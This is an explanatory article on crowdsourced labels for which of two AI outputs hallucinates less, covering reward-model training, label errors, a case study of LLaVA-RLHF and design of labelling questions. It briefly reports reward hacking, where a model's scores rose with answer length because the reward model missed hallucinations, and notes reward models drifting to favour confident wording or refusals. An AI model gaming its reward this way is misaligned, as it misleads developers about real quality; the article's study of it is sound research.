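# Crowdsourced labels for which of two model outputs hallucinates less: testing labellers, measuring agreement and judging label quality

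## What the labels are and how a reward model uses them

A hallucination is a statement in an AI model's output that the given image, the source text or the known facts do not support. For example, a model may mention a kettle that is not in the photograph it is describing, or invent the year of birth in a biography. To reduce hallucinations, a developer can have the model produce two outputs for each of thousands of prompts and pay people to label the one in each pair that contains fewer hallucinations. The developer then uses these labels to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any output a score. The developer uses those scores to train the first model further or to pick the best of several outputs.

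The labellers, who mark which output hallucinates less, are usually crowdworkers paid per task. Crowdworkers labelled the 10,000 comparisons used to train LLaVA-RLHF, a model that answers questions about images. Labellers make mistakes, and a reward model trained on mistaken labels can give the higher score to the output with more hallucinations.

### Checking against a source and checking against the world

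*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "hallucination" from machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence, through summarisation, where it meant anything the source document did not support, to its present loose use for any fluent falsehood. Early work on image models used it for objects or attributes that did not match the picture. The older and newer senses can lead to opposite judgements of the same answer. Suppose a prompt includes the statement that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then asks where he lives, and the model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher on general question answering would call it true.

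Liu and colleagues' solution is to define an explicit standard that specifies what counts as the truth for the task, which part of that truth the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. The choice of standard also determines how much work labellers must do for each label.

Labelling is easier when the labeller can see the source that the output should match. In one worked example from Liu and colleagues, a news article reports that a company earned $2.1 billion in a quarter and missed analysts' expectations. The model's summary gets the revenue right but claims that the company beat expectations. A careful reader can find the error by checking the article, without knowing anything about the company or finance. Labellers can check a description of a photograph against the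 photograph in the same way.

In the other case, the prompt doesn't contain the information needed to check the answer. Suppose a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and a model answers Haruki Murakami and adds that his novels explore alienation and surrealism. The second claim is true, which makes the first more believable, but the winner was Jon Fosse. A labeller must already know this or look it up, and a long answer may contain twenty claims that need the same check.

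*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a test of hallucination in language models, similarly separates intrinsic hallucinations, which conflict with the input and which a reader can generally verify easily, from extrinsic ones, which the input can neither support nor refute. However, it defines extrinsic hallucination relative to the model's training data and treats factual correctness separately. Under this definition, a model whose training data end in September 2023 does not hallucinate if it gives Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, even after the Paris games. Crowdworkers cannot inspect training data, so they can only compare the answer with what is known about the world. By that standard, the Tokyo answer is wrong.

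The available evidence neither confirms nor refutes some claims. Liu and colleagues would mark these "unknown" and not automatically count them as hallucinations. The broader definition does count them, because it requires a statement to have support. Labellers who are not told which rule applies will decide for themselves, and probably not all in the same way.

*HalluWorld* (2026) tested a dozen models in artificial environments where the truth is fully specified. The leading models now make few errors about information directly in view, but they still make errors of memory and errors in predicting what an action will cause. If real use follows the same pattern, labellers will see fewer mistakes that they can spot at a glance.

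### The preference pair

All this work uses preference pairs, each consisting of two outputs for the same prompt and a label recording which one is better on a stated criterion. The better output is usually called "chosen" and the other "rejected". These names can mislead because, as Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the other. For example, a description with one invented object is chosen over one with four. The label records only which output is better, not which statements were wrong or whether the two outputs were close in quality.

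A score out of five depends on how strict the labeller is, although it carries more information than a comparison. Two labellers can find the same errors in a description and still give it a three and a four, and the same labeller may grow stricter over an afternoon. In a comparison, the strictness applies to both outputs and largely cancels. Lambert reports that developers commonly train on relative judgements and keep any ratings as supplementary data. Meta's Llama 2 team chose two-way comparisons mainly for another reason, which was to cover a wider variety of prompts (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023).

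Comparisons work less well when the two outputs are close in quality. Touvron and colleagues asked annotators how much better the chosen output was. Their reward model for helpfulness matched the annotators' choice on 80.7% of the helpfulness test pairs where one output was rated "significantly better". Where the difference was negligible or the annotator was unsure, it matched on 54.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

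The method grew out of earlier data collection that was not specifically about hallucination. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces it from control problems, where people judged the behaviour of artificial agents, to early language-model work in which people picked from four outputs, and then to comparisons of pairs of summaries and general chat. Most of these projects collected judgements of which output people liked better. Labelling for hallucination uses the same format, but labellers do something closer to fact-checking.

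### Who does the labelling

For two decades, Amazon Mechanical Turk was the best-known marketplace for such work. It closed on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026). TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) names Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific among the newer firms in the field. On Mechanical Turk, a requester (the person or company offering work) posted tasks with a description, a price and a time limit, and approved workers could accept them. Amazon's *Approving and rejecting work* explains that workers were paid once the requester approved the result, or automatically after a preset delay. A rejected task paid nothing and lowered the worker's approval rate, roughly the share of past work that requesters had accepted. CloudResearch's *Rejecting Workers* warns requesters that this could keep the worker out of later studies.

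Pay was often a few cents per task. Kauffman (2026), a former full-time worker on the platform, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that the work was typically underpaid, though a handful of institutions followed fair-pay guidelines. A worker labelling hallucinations earns the same for a ten-second impression as for a five-minute search, so unless the fee allows for the search, careful workers lose money by doing it. A high approval rate offers only limited protection against careless labels, because requesters can approve work without reading it.

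### From labels to scores

A reward model is usually a language model with its next-word prediction layer replaced by a small new layer. The new layer turns the model's internal representation of a prompt $x$ and output $y$ into a single number, the score $r(x, y)$. Labellers only compare outputs, so training has to infer the scores from those comparisons.

The link is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It turns the scores of two outputs A and B into a probability that A will be the preferred one:

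$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The second form follows on dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$. The function $\sigma$, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

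$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If two descriptions of a photograph have scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1 and $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73, so the first description has a 73% chance of being preferred. If the labeller chose it, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31, using the natural logarithm. If the label is reversed, whether because the labeller made a slip or overlooked an invented object, the probability of the recorded choice is only 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. The same calculation for other score differences gives the following:

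| Score of first output minus score of second | Chance that the first is preferred | Loss if the label agrees | Loss if the label is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

When a reward model scores one output much higher than the other, a label that agrees with that order changes the model very little, but a label that reverses it produces a large loss and a strong correction. If the model had the order right, that correction pushes it in the wrong direction.

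The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%, so a score of 1.2 is not a count of hallucinations and has no meaning by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. It concludes that a developer should judge a reward model by its accuracy on pairs held out of training (the validation set), by how well its probabilities match observed frequencies and by the behaviour that results from using it. Once trained, the reward model can score a single output alone.

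Bradley-Terry training is an old design, but Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, still count it as one of the two dominant approaches, the other being models that write out a verdict in words. They object that people disagree about outputs for good reasons and that a single score erases the disagreement. This is a fair objection for general preference data, since one reader wants brevity and another wants detail. It has less force when labellers judge which description invents fewer objects, because the photograph usually shows the answer. Some room for judgement remains, because an output with one grave falsehood has fewer hallucinations than an output with three trivial ones, yet many sensible people would call the first one worse.

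### Agreement, accuracy and two kinds of error

Most hallucination comparisons have a right answer, so researchers can measure the accuracy of labels as well as the agreement between labellers. Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two labellers give the same label. Label accuracy is the share of labels that match the correct answer. Agreement is much easier to measure because it needs only a second labeller, while accuracy needs somebody to establish the correct answer.

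Agreement between labellers is weak evidence of their accuracy. Suppose two labellers must choose one output from each pair, and they agree on 68% of pairs. Exactly one of them is wrong on each of the other 32%, so their average accuracy is at most 84%. It could be as low as 16%, if they were both wrong every time they agreed. Two labellers who are each right 80% of the time, and whose errors are independent, would also agree on 68% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2). Statistics that correct for chance agreement have the same limitation, because they too compare labellers only with each other.

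Whether the good or the bad reading holds depends on the kind of error. A random error is a wrong label unrelated to the features of the two outputs, such as one caused by a misplaced click or a moment of inattention. A systematic error is a wrong label that some feature of an output makes more likely, and many labellers will share it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, gives the example that matters most here, a labeller who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. Lambert adds that an answer's length, formatting and opening words can also sway a labeller's choice.

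Random slips and errors that labellers share affect the reward model differently. If a share $p$ of labels favours output A over output B, the average loss is lowest when $\sigma(r_A - r_B) = p$. Suppose A is the better output and labellers choose it 73% of the time, with random slips making up the rest. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is then 1 in favour of A. The slips shrink the gap, which would keep growing if the labels were perfect, but the order is right and more labels will make it more certain. Now suppose B contains an invented date in a confident sentence that persuades 60% of labellers to choose B. The best-fitting gap is then 0.41 in favour of B, and more labels of the same kind will make this wrong order more certain. The reward model also pools thousands of pairs, so if confident wording predicts the label across them, the model will give confident wording a higher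 score.

A simulation supports the milder view of random error. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained on 300,000 artificial comparisons, of which 33.6% differed from their noise-free versions. The scaling trend predicted by its theory still held, with a slightly looser fit. The paper's explanation is that noisy labels need larger samples before the noise averages out. However, the conditions were favourable because the noise came from the Bradley-Terry model itself. Reversals therefore fell mostly on pairs with similar scores, and none came from a shared preference among labellers for confident prose.

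A validation set labelled by the same crowd will not expose such a weakness. If its labels also favour the more confidently worded output, a reward model that has learned the same preference will score well on them.

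## One collection from start to finish: the LLaVA-RLHF labels

LLaVA is a 2023 model that joins an image encoder to a language model to answer questions about pictures. Its developers trained it on about 150,000 conversations that GPT-4 wrote from captions and object locations, without seeing the pictures. Some of those conversations describe things that are not in the image. Later that year, Sun, Shen and colleagues set out to reduce LLaVA's hallucinations with human labels. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen et al., 2024) presents the result, LLaVA-RLHF, as the first model of its kind to use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model towards outputs that a reward model scores highly.

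The researchers collected labels on LLaVA's own outputs, rather than writing better answers for it to copy, to avoid teaching it to guess. A person can read the name of a café on a menu that is only a blur to the model, and a model trained to reproduce the person's answer learns to give names it can't read. Labels on the model's own outputs instead reward or penalise what it does with the visual detail it can make out.

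The first version of the paper (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) contains the instructions to labellers and the main results. Only the 2024 conference version, which has the same title, includes the number of labellers, the test they took and their agreement, mainly in an appendix.

### Ten thousand pairs

The team held 60,000 LLaVA conversations out of the model's initial training and used 10,000 of them for labelling. For each one, they kept the image and the conversation up to the last question, then used a model to generate new replies to that question. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to 0.7, high enough for two replies to differ. But both replies came from the same model given the same image, so they could easily share a mistake.

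*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* is inconsistent about which model produced the outputs that labellers compared. In the main text, it is Sun and colleagues' own fine-tuned model, apparently LLaVA-SFT+, a version of LLaVA trained further on 122,000 examples drawn from human-written questions, answers and captions. In an appendix, it is the original 7B (seven-billion-parameter) LLaVA, and the project page also names LLaVA. The original hallucinated more often than LLaVA-SFT+ in the team's own tests, so the choice of model affects which mistakes the labellers could see and the reward model could learn from.

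The team left the earlier turns of each conversation as GPT-4 had written them. They worried that these turns might contain hallucinations, so in the later reinforcement learning stage they used only the opening question of each conversation. But labellers saw the whole conversation when they judged the last reply, so a reply that fitted an earlier false statement could look consistent while contradicting the photograph.

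### Two questions, one label

The instructions told labellers to put honesty first. If one reply had more hallucinations than the other, they should choose the more honest one. If neither had any, they should choose the more helpful one. On the form, labellers then marked which reply had fewer hallucinations "in terms of the given image". Those who marked a tie were also asked which reply was "more helpful or less incorrect".

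The form and the instructions don't quite match. The instructions told labellers to compare helpfulness only when neither reply hallucinated, but the form had them do so whenever the replies tied on hallucination, even if each reply had invented one object. The instructions also defined hallucinations as inaccuracies that neither the image nor real-world knowledge supports, but the form's question mentioned only the image. If a reply describes a tower correctly but gives the wrong year for its construction, the error is a hallucination under the definition but arguably not under the question.

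A more serious problem is that the training data record only which output in each pair was preferred, and the loss treats every preference alike. A label chosen because one reply invented fewer objects has the same effect on the reward model as a label chosen because neither reply invented anything but one was more useful. The team knew they could train a separate reward model for honesty but left it for future work.

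The LLaVA-RLHF paper does not report how many pairs labellers decided on hallucination and how many on helpfulness. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), a rival project that collected corrections from people, reused what it describes as LLaVA-RLHF's 2,200 preference pairs on hallucination. If labellers decided only those pairs on hallucination, the other 78% of the 10,000 labels record judgements of helpfulness.

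### An example with the wrong label

The paper prints three of the worked examples that the team gave labellers. In one, a user asks how the sleeping environment benefits a cat on a couch. Response 1 mentions that the cat's front paws are tucked under its chest. Response 2 describes a soft couch and never mentions the paws. Response 1 is labelled as having fewer hallucinations, but according to the explanation printed directly below the label, Response 1 hallucinates, because the paws are in front of the chest, and Response 2 is factual.

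The mistake is probably in the label. An illustration elsewhere in the paper uses shortened forms of the same two replies and appears to mark the one without the paws as better. The 2023 version that Sun and colleagues released contains the same contradiction, and nobody corrected it before the conference. It is unknown whether labellers saw the example in this form. Any who did would have had to choose between trusting the label and trusting the explanation.

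The other two examples are consistent, though one is hard to learn from. It compares two descriptions of a city street. According to the explanation, one mentions an Apple store when there is "an Apple shop but no Apple store" and includes nonexistent parked vehicles, while the other includes a nonexistent umbrella. The description with the umbrella wins. It also suggests that the city is "possibly Hong Kong", but the explanation doesn't mention this, so a labeller could not tell from it whether a hedged guess counts as a hallucination. The third example shows a skier. Both replies are factual, and the more helpful one wins.

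### Twenty-eight labellers

Sun and colleagues hired 28 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk using a five-question qualification test. They do not give the questions, the pass mark or how many people failed. A test this short can at best screen out people who are guessing.

The work was very unevenly divided. The least active labeller did 30 items, a quarter of labellers did 81 or fewer, half did 278 or fewer, and three quarters did 419 or fewer. The busiest did 4,006. The average was about 540, which for 28 people comes to roughly 15,100 items, about 50% more than the 10,000 labels in the collection. The paper doesn't explain the surplus, which might consist of trial runs, pairs that several people labelled to measure agreement, or discarded work.

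So one person supplied between 26% and 40% of the labels. The lower figure is 4,006 divided by 15,100, and the higher one assumes that all of this person's work went into the final 10,000. The quartiles imply that the 21 least active labellers did at most about 5,400 items between them (seven people with up to 81 each, seven with up to 278 and seven with up to 419). The seven busiest must therefore have done at least about 9,600, nearly two thirds of the total. If the busiest labeller had a habit such as favouring the longer description, it would affect a large part of the data.

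The cost is uncertain too. The main text gives a cost of $3,000 for the 10,000 preferences, or 30 cents each. The appendix gives a total of $5,000 including trials, or 50 cents per preference in the final collection and 33 cents per item labelled. Trials may account for the whole difference. The paper gives no working times, so hourly pay is unknown. If all of the $5,000 went to labellers, they earned 33 cents per pair, which is about $20 an hour if each pair took one minute and about $5 an hour if it took four.

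The paper's only measure of label quality is agreement between labellers, which was 69% on a hold-out set. Labels with that rate of agreement could be fairly good or poor. The paper doesn't report how large the hold-out set was, how many people labelled each pair, or whether "tie" counted as a separate answer. It also reports no check of the labels against correct answers after the qualification test.

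### From the labels to a reward model

The reward model started as a copy of the 13B LLaVA-SFT+ model. Sun and colleagues trained it for a single pass through the labels, to avoid overfitting, and held out 500 pairs to decide when to stop. It scored the labellers' choice higher on 65% of those pairs. They describe this as near the 69% agreement between labellers, though whether 65% is close to the best achievable depends on how many of the labels are wrong. With 500 pairs, sampling error alone is about four percentage points either way. The 65% may also be slightly too high, because the same pairs determined when training stopped.

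In early experiments, the reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in the outputs of the model it was supposed to improve. That model's scores rose as its answers grew longer, and longer answers left more room for hallucinations. This is a case of reward hacking, where a model learns to score well without getting better at the task.

Other developers had dealt with reward hacking by collecting fresh labels on the new outputs. The LLaVA-RLHF team thought this too expensive, so they kept the existing preference labels and gave the reward model more information, a method they call Fact-RLHF. Alongside each image, the reward model received text that people had already written about it, usually five captions. In the team's example, a photograph shows the sign of a Mexican fast-food restaurant, and the model's answer describes the food as American. A reward model that cannot make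 out the sign may fail to penalise this error. With a caption that includes the words on the sign, it can give the answer a lower score.

Captions were not the only addition. Fact-RLHF also gave 2 points for a correct answer to questions with an answer key, took away 8 for an unfinished reply and adjusted the score for length. The length adjustment for a detailed description was

$$-40 \times \frac{\text{number of tokens in the reply}}{896}$$

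where a token is a word or part of a word. A description of 112 tokens lost 5 points and one of 224 tokens lost 10. For general questions the multiplier was a milder −10. For questions that called for complex reasoning it was +2.5, so there the adjustment rewarded length.

### Better scores, the same hallucination rate

The team wrote MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions about images, to measure the outcome. They chose questions on which the original 13B LLaVA hallucinated, covering eight kinds of error, such as miscounting objects or describing something that isn't there. GPT-4 graded each answer from 0 to 6. Answers with a hallucination scored 0 to 2 and answers without one scored 3 to 6, with more informative answers higher in each range. The team also used LLaVA-Bench, an existing test of general answer quality, also graded by GPT-4.

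| 7B model | Size of reward model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-SFT+, before RLHF | none | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 7B | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 13B | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| Fact-RLHF | 13B | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Ordinary RLHF on the human labels improved the answers in general but not the score on the hallucination benchmark. Fact-RLHF raised that score from 1.8 to 2.1, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the captions from the effects of the answer key and the length adjustment.

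The gain may also be only slightly larger than the noise in the scores. Sun and colleagues give the original 7B LLaVA an MMHal-Bench score of 1.3 in this comparison and 1.55 in their detailed results, and they don't explain the difference. Its scores on three other benchmarks are identical in both places. If the difference comes from grading the same model twice, regrading can change the score by nearly as much as Fact-RLHF did.

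The detailed results also include the share of answers that contained a hallucination:

| Model | MMHal-Bench score | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 1.55 | 76% |
| LLaVA-SFT+ 7B | 1.76 | 67% |
| LLaVA-RLHF 7B | 2.05 | 68% |
| LLaVA 13B | 1.11 | 84% |
| LLaVA-SFT+ 13B | 2.43 | 55% |
| LLaVA-RLHF 13B | 2.53 | 57% |

At both sizes, the fall in hallucination came from the extra training on human-written data, before the preference labels were used. After RLHF, the number of hallucinated answers to the 96 questions rose by one at 7B and by two at 13B. These increases are too small to show that RLHF did harm, but there is no sign of the reduction that the labels were meant to bring about. Since the number of hallucinated answers did not fall, the higher scores must have come from answers that GPT-4 considered more informative. That is roughly what one would expect if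 most of the labels were about helpfulness, though a weak reward model could equally explain it.

Three evaluators compared answers from LLaVA-SFT+ and LLaVA-RLHF without knowing which was which, and they preferred LLaVA-RLHF more often. At 7B, LLaVA-RLHF won 35 comparisons, lost 20 and tied 41. At 13B, it won 49, lost 11 and tied 36. The team presents this as evidence that the answers were more helpful. The result is also compatible with an unchanged hallucination rate, because evaluators may prefer a fuller answer even if it contains the same error.

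GPT-4 may be a poor judge here. The version the team used could not process images, so they gave it the names of objects in the picture and a reference answer written by a person. They found that its judgements of hallucination matched people's 94% of the time on the outputs of two models. Yu and colleagues found GPT-4 unreliable because the written information about each image was incomplete, so they had people judge the answers. These judges found hallucinations in 65.6% of LLaVA-RLHF's answers to the same 96 questions and in 70.8% of the original LLaVA's. The gap was much wider on long descriptions, where 38.1% of LLaVA-RLHF's and 63.0% of LLaVA's mentioned objects that weren't in the picture. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the labels. Yu and colleagues did not test LLaVA-SFT+, so the extra human-written data could explain the whole improvement.

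### What became of the labels

Yu and colleagues also tested the LLaVA-RLHF labels as training data. For their own data, they had asked people to rewrite the hallucinated parts of a model's answers instead of choosing between two answers. When they trained that model on 200 of these corrections, it hallucinated about as often as when they trained it on the 2,200 LLaVA-RLHF comparisons. They attribute this to the corrections giving clearer and more direct feedback. Part of the advantage may also come from the corrections addressing that model's own mistakes, while the comparisons addressed LLaVA's.

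A year later Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLaVA-Critic*, trained a model to judge other models' answers about images. They report that its preferences worked better for training than those of the LLaVA-RLHF reward model. The new judge's own training data, however, included 9,400 human-labelled pairs from LLaVA-RLHF. For each pair, Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4o write reasons for the human labeller's preference, so where the label was wrong, GPT-4o had to argue for the worse answer.

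Later collections are much larger. *MM-RLHF*, by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, offers 120,000 comparisons labelled by people. The benchmark, MMHal-Bench, has lasted better than the labels. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) still uses it, but takes many of its training pairs from RLAIF-V, a collection judged by AI models.

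## Writing the comparison question and choosing the pairs

A question such as "Which description contains fewer hallucinations?" has no single answer when the descriptions differ in length or their errors differ in seriousness. The developer can settle most of these cases beforehand with a few sentences of instructions, and avoid others by choosing which pairs to label.

### What "fewer" means

Suppose one description of a photograph makes 12 claims, 2 of them false, and another makes 4 claims, 1 of them false. The second description is better by count because it has fewer false claims, but the first is better by rate because 17% of its claims are false, compared with 25% of the second's.

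The choice can change which model looks better. Yu and colleagues measured both the share of descriptions with at least one invented object and the share of all mentioned objects that were invented. They compared LLaVA-RLHF with LRV, a model that keeps its answers short. LRV did better on the first measure (32.3% against 38.1%) and worse on the second (22.3% against 18.9%). Like a count of errors, the first measure favours short answers, because every extra object is another chance to be wrong.

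If the labels follow a count of hallucinations, a model can improve its score by writing less, and if they follow a rate, it can do so by adding safe remarks, such as that the photograph is in colour. *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2023) uses a rate because a model that outputs nothing never hallucinates but is useless. It divides the number of inaccurate words by the total number of words, leaving out passages of interpretation. An error that takes up more words therefore counts for more, though length is only a rough guide to how much an error matters.

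A count is more practical for crowdworkers because they only have to find the false claims. A rate also requires them to split the whole text into claims, which they will not all do the same way. The count is biased towards short outputs, but the developer can reduce this bias by pairing outputs of similar length, because the output with fewer false claims then nearly always has the lower rate too.

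Neither definition accounts for severity. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave each hallucination 1 point if it concerned a minor detail, 2 if it was noticeable but left the scene understandable, and 3 if it fundamentally changed the reader's understanding. They averaged the points over all the sentences in the answer so that length would not distort the result. In the example above, suppose each claim is one sentence. Two major errors in 12 sentences average 0.5, and one minor error in 4 sentences averages 0.25, so the second description is now better even though its error rate is higher. Xiao and colleagues wrote this scale for GPT-4 to apply, and people may disagree about which details are minor and which are noticeable.

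*CHiP* (2025) uses a simpler rule, under which its three expert evaluators rank invented objects as more severe than wrong attributes or surroundings. This rule is easier to apply consistently, but it gives the wrong ranking when the attribute matters more, as when a description calls a red traffic light green.

An output can also avoid getting things wrong by leaving them out. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) told its annotators to treat major omissions as faults. If the prompt asks for a detailed caption, "this is a photo of a person" is inadequate although nothing in it is false. That rule suits the paper's purpose of judging overall quality, but in a hallucination label it would mix false statements with omissions, which the developer may want to keep separate. Ignoring omissions altogether also has a drawback. Gunjal and colleagues noticed that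 their model's descriptions had become slightly more generic after training against hallucination alone.

The extreme case is a refusal. "I can't tell from this picture" contains no false claims, so if labellers count false claims, it beats every answer with an error, and a reward model trained on such labels will learn to favour refusals. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways of dealing with this in GopherCite, a DeepMind model that answers questions and quotes evidence for its answers. In a test on common misconceptions, labellers judged separately whether an answer was truthful and informative, and were told that "I don't know" was truthful but not informative. In training, the model always attempted an answer, but the finished system could substitute "I don't know" when the reward model's score fell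 below a threshold. When it attempted only 70% of a set of factual questions, the share of attempted answers that labellers judged good rose from 80% to over 90%.

The following wording, for descriptions of photographs, gives a rule for each of these points. A developer could justify other rules, but all labellers need to follow the same ones.

| Open point | Wording for labellers |
|---|---|
| Count or rate | Count the false statements in each description. Choose the description with the smaller number, even if it is shorter. |
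| Repetition | Count an error once, however often the description repeats it. |
| Severity | If only one description has an error that changes what a reader would think is happening, choose the other, whatever the counts. |
| Omissions | Do not count missing details as errors. Use the separate question about detail. |
| Refusals | If a reply declines to describe the picture, mark it "declined" and do not compare the pair. |
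| Hedged guesses | Count "possibly Hong Kong" as an error only if the photograph rules it out. |

A pilot shows whether such rules work. In Yasunaga and colleagues' early rounds, some annotators marked answers down over details they could not determine from the image, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers then told annotators to concentrate on major, objective errors and major omissions, and explained what counted as each. The share of answers on which all three annotators agreed about correctness rose from 61% to 75%. Accuracy may have risen less, because labellers agree more often when told to overlook the errors that are hardest to judge.

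### One question or several

GopherCite's labellers saw a question and two answers, each with a quotation beside it. They judged whether each answer was plausible (a reasonable reply to the question in a conversation) and supported (the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true). They then chose the answer they preferred.

The two judgements can differ for the same answer. GopherCite was asked to name a town in West Yorkshire, on the river Aire, that is home to a rugby league team. It correctly answered Castleford and quoted a sentence about the town's rugby team. The answer was rated plausible but not supported, because the quotation mentions neither the county nor the river.

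If only one answer was both plausible and supported, labellers had to prefer it. Otherwise they could choose freely, and the instructions suggested looking for answers that were more helpful, quicker to read or more fluent. So the final preference still mixed support with style, much as LLaVA-RLHF's single label mixed hallucination with helpfulness. But Menick and colleagues also kept the separate judgements, and trained the reward model on 33,242 rated pairs to predict both the preference and whether each answer was plausible and supported. The second task teaches the reward model whether an answer is acceptable at all, which comparisons can't show.

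Yasunaga and colleagues had annotators mark each answer correct or incorrect and then compare the two. Pairs with exactly one correct answer went into a set that tests correctness, and the rest went into a set that tests preference. Developers could sort training pairs the same way.

Other recent multimodal collections with published guidelines also ask annotators for more than an overall choice. MM-RLHF's annotators scored every answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, then ranked the answers overall and gave reasons. *Omni-Reward* (2025) asks annotators to identify the dimensions, such as relevance or coherence, on which one response is better than the other.

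These extra judgements take time. Zhang and colleagues report that their annotators needed over eight minutes on average for an image question with long answers. Their 30,000 questions yielded 120,000 pairs, four per question, so each pair took about two minutes if the long-answer questions also averaged four pairs. Even when the questions are separate, a labeller who likes an answer may read it less critically for errors. Asking about hallucination before helpfulness should make this less likely.

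### What the labeller sees

GopherCite's evidence boxes let labellers compare a short answer with a short passage instead of searching for evidence. The interface showed the source page's title but not its address, and labellers had instructions to assume that Wikipedia was correct and not to search elsewhere.

The one exception was that labellers who knew an answer was false had to mark it unsupported, even if the quotation supported it. Outside knowledge could count against an answer but not in its favour. This is sensible if the aim is to reduce false answers, but two labellers who know different things will give different labels to the same pair.

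The drawback is that a "supported" answer can still be false. The model chose its own quotations and could pick a misleading one even from a reliable source, or quote a page about a fictional world as if it described the real one. Menick and colleagues found no improvement in truthfulness on the test of common misconceptions. A developer who shows labellers evidence chosen by the model is therefore collecting labels on whether an answer matches its evidence, and needs a separate check on the quality of that evidence.

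When labellers compare image descriptions, the photograph is the evidence, and the main danger is showing them something else that influences their choice. For example, displaying the current reward model's ranking beside the two outputs saves time, but labellers who defer to it will repeat the model's mistakes in their labels. The position of the outputs on the screen can also influence labellers, so GopherCite's interface randomised which answer came first.

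### Whether to allow ties

Labellers comparing GopherCite's answers could mark a tie because both were good, mark a tie because both were bad, or say they were unsure. The instructions asked them to look for a reason to choose before using any of these options, and to explain their choice in at least seven words. Without such a requirement, labellers can finish a difficult pair most quickly by marking a tie.

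A tie is still useful for training. Menick and colleagues treated it as a preference of 50% for each answer. With $d$ as the difference between the two scores, the loss becomes

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-d)$$

which is smallest when $d = 0$. The tie therefore pulls the two scores together. It can't tell the reward model whether both answers were good or both were bad, since the loss depends only on the difference, so the developer has to record that separately.

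If the form doesn't allow ties, labellers have to break them. Picking at random has the same average effect as marking a tie, but always picking the longer or smoother output introduces a systematic error.

Zhang and colleagues used a third method, in which annotators wrote a correct answer when all the answers to a question were poor, and added deliberate errors to one answer when all were equally good. Every question could therefore be used, and the correct label for each new pair was known from the start. However, inserted errors and hand-written answers may look different from a model's own text, and a reward model can then learn to recognise the editing instead of the hallucination.

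### Ratings, pairs and best-worst choices

People agree more when they compare outputs than when they rate them one at a time, though the evidence on hallucination itself comes mostly from one study of news summaries. In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) took 100 articles from each of two datasets, CNN/DailyMail (CNN/DM) and XSum, and had four models summarise every article. CNN/DM summaries are about three sentences long, and XSum summaries are one sentence. Mechanical Turk workers judged how well the summaries matched the articles, with three workers labelling each block of five articles and their 20 summaries.

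Some workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10. Others picked the most and the least consistent of the four summaries, a method called best-worst scaling. In another version, they also scored the gap between those two on a three-point scale. For each format, the table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when labellers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

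| Answer format | CNN/DM | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Best and worst of four | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Best and worst, with the size of the gap | 0.29 | 0.31 |

On CNN/DM, agreement between the five-point ratings was barely better than chance. Most of these summaries had few errors, so the ratings bunched at 4 and 5. Tang and colleagues suggest that having to choose between summaries made workers look for the differences. XSum summaries varied more in quality, and the format mattered much less for them. Preference pairs are often like the CNN/DM summaries, because both outputs come from the same model and neither is obviously bad.

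Ratings were also unstable over time. When 43 workers repeated their work a week later, without knowing in advance that they would, their ratings on a five-point scale changed by 0.92 points on average. Most of the CNN/DM ratings were 4 or 5, so a change of that size can easily reverse the order of two summaries.

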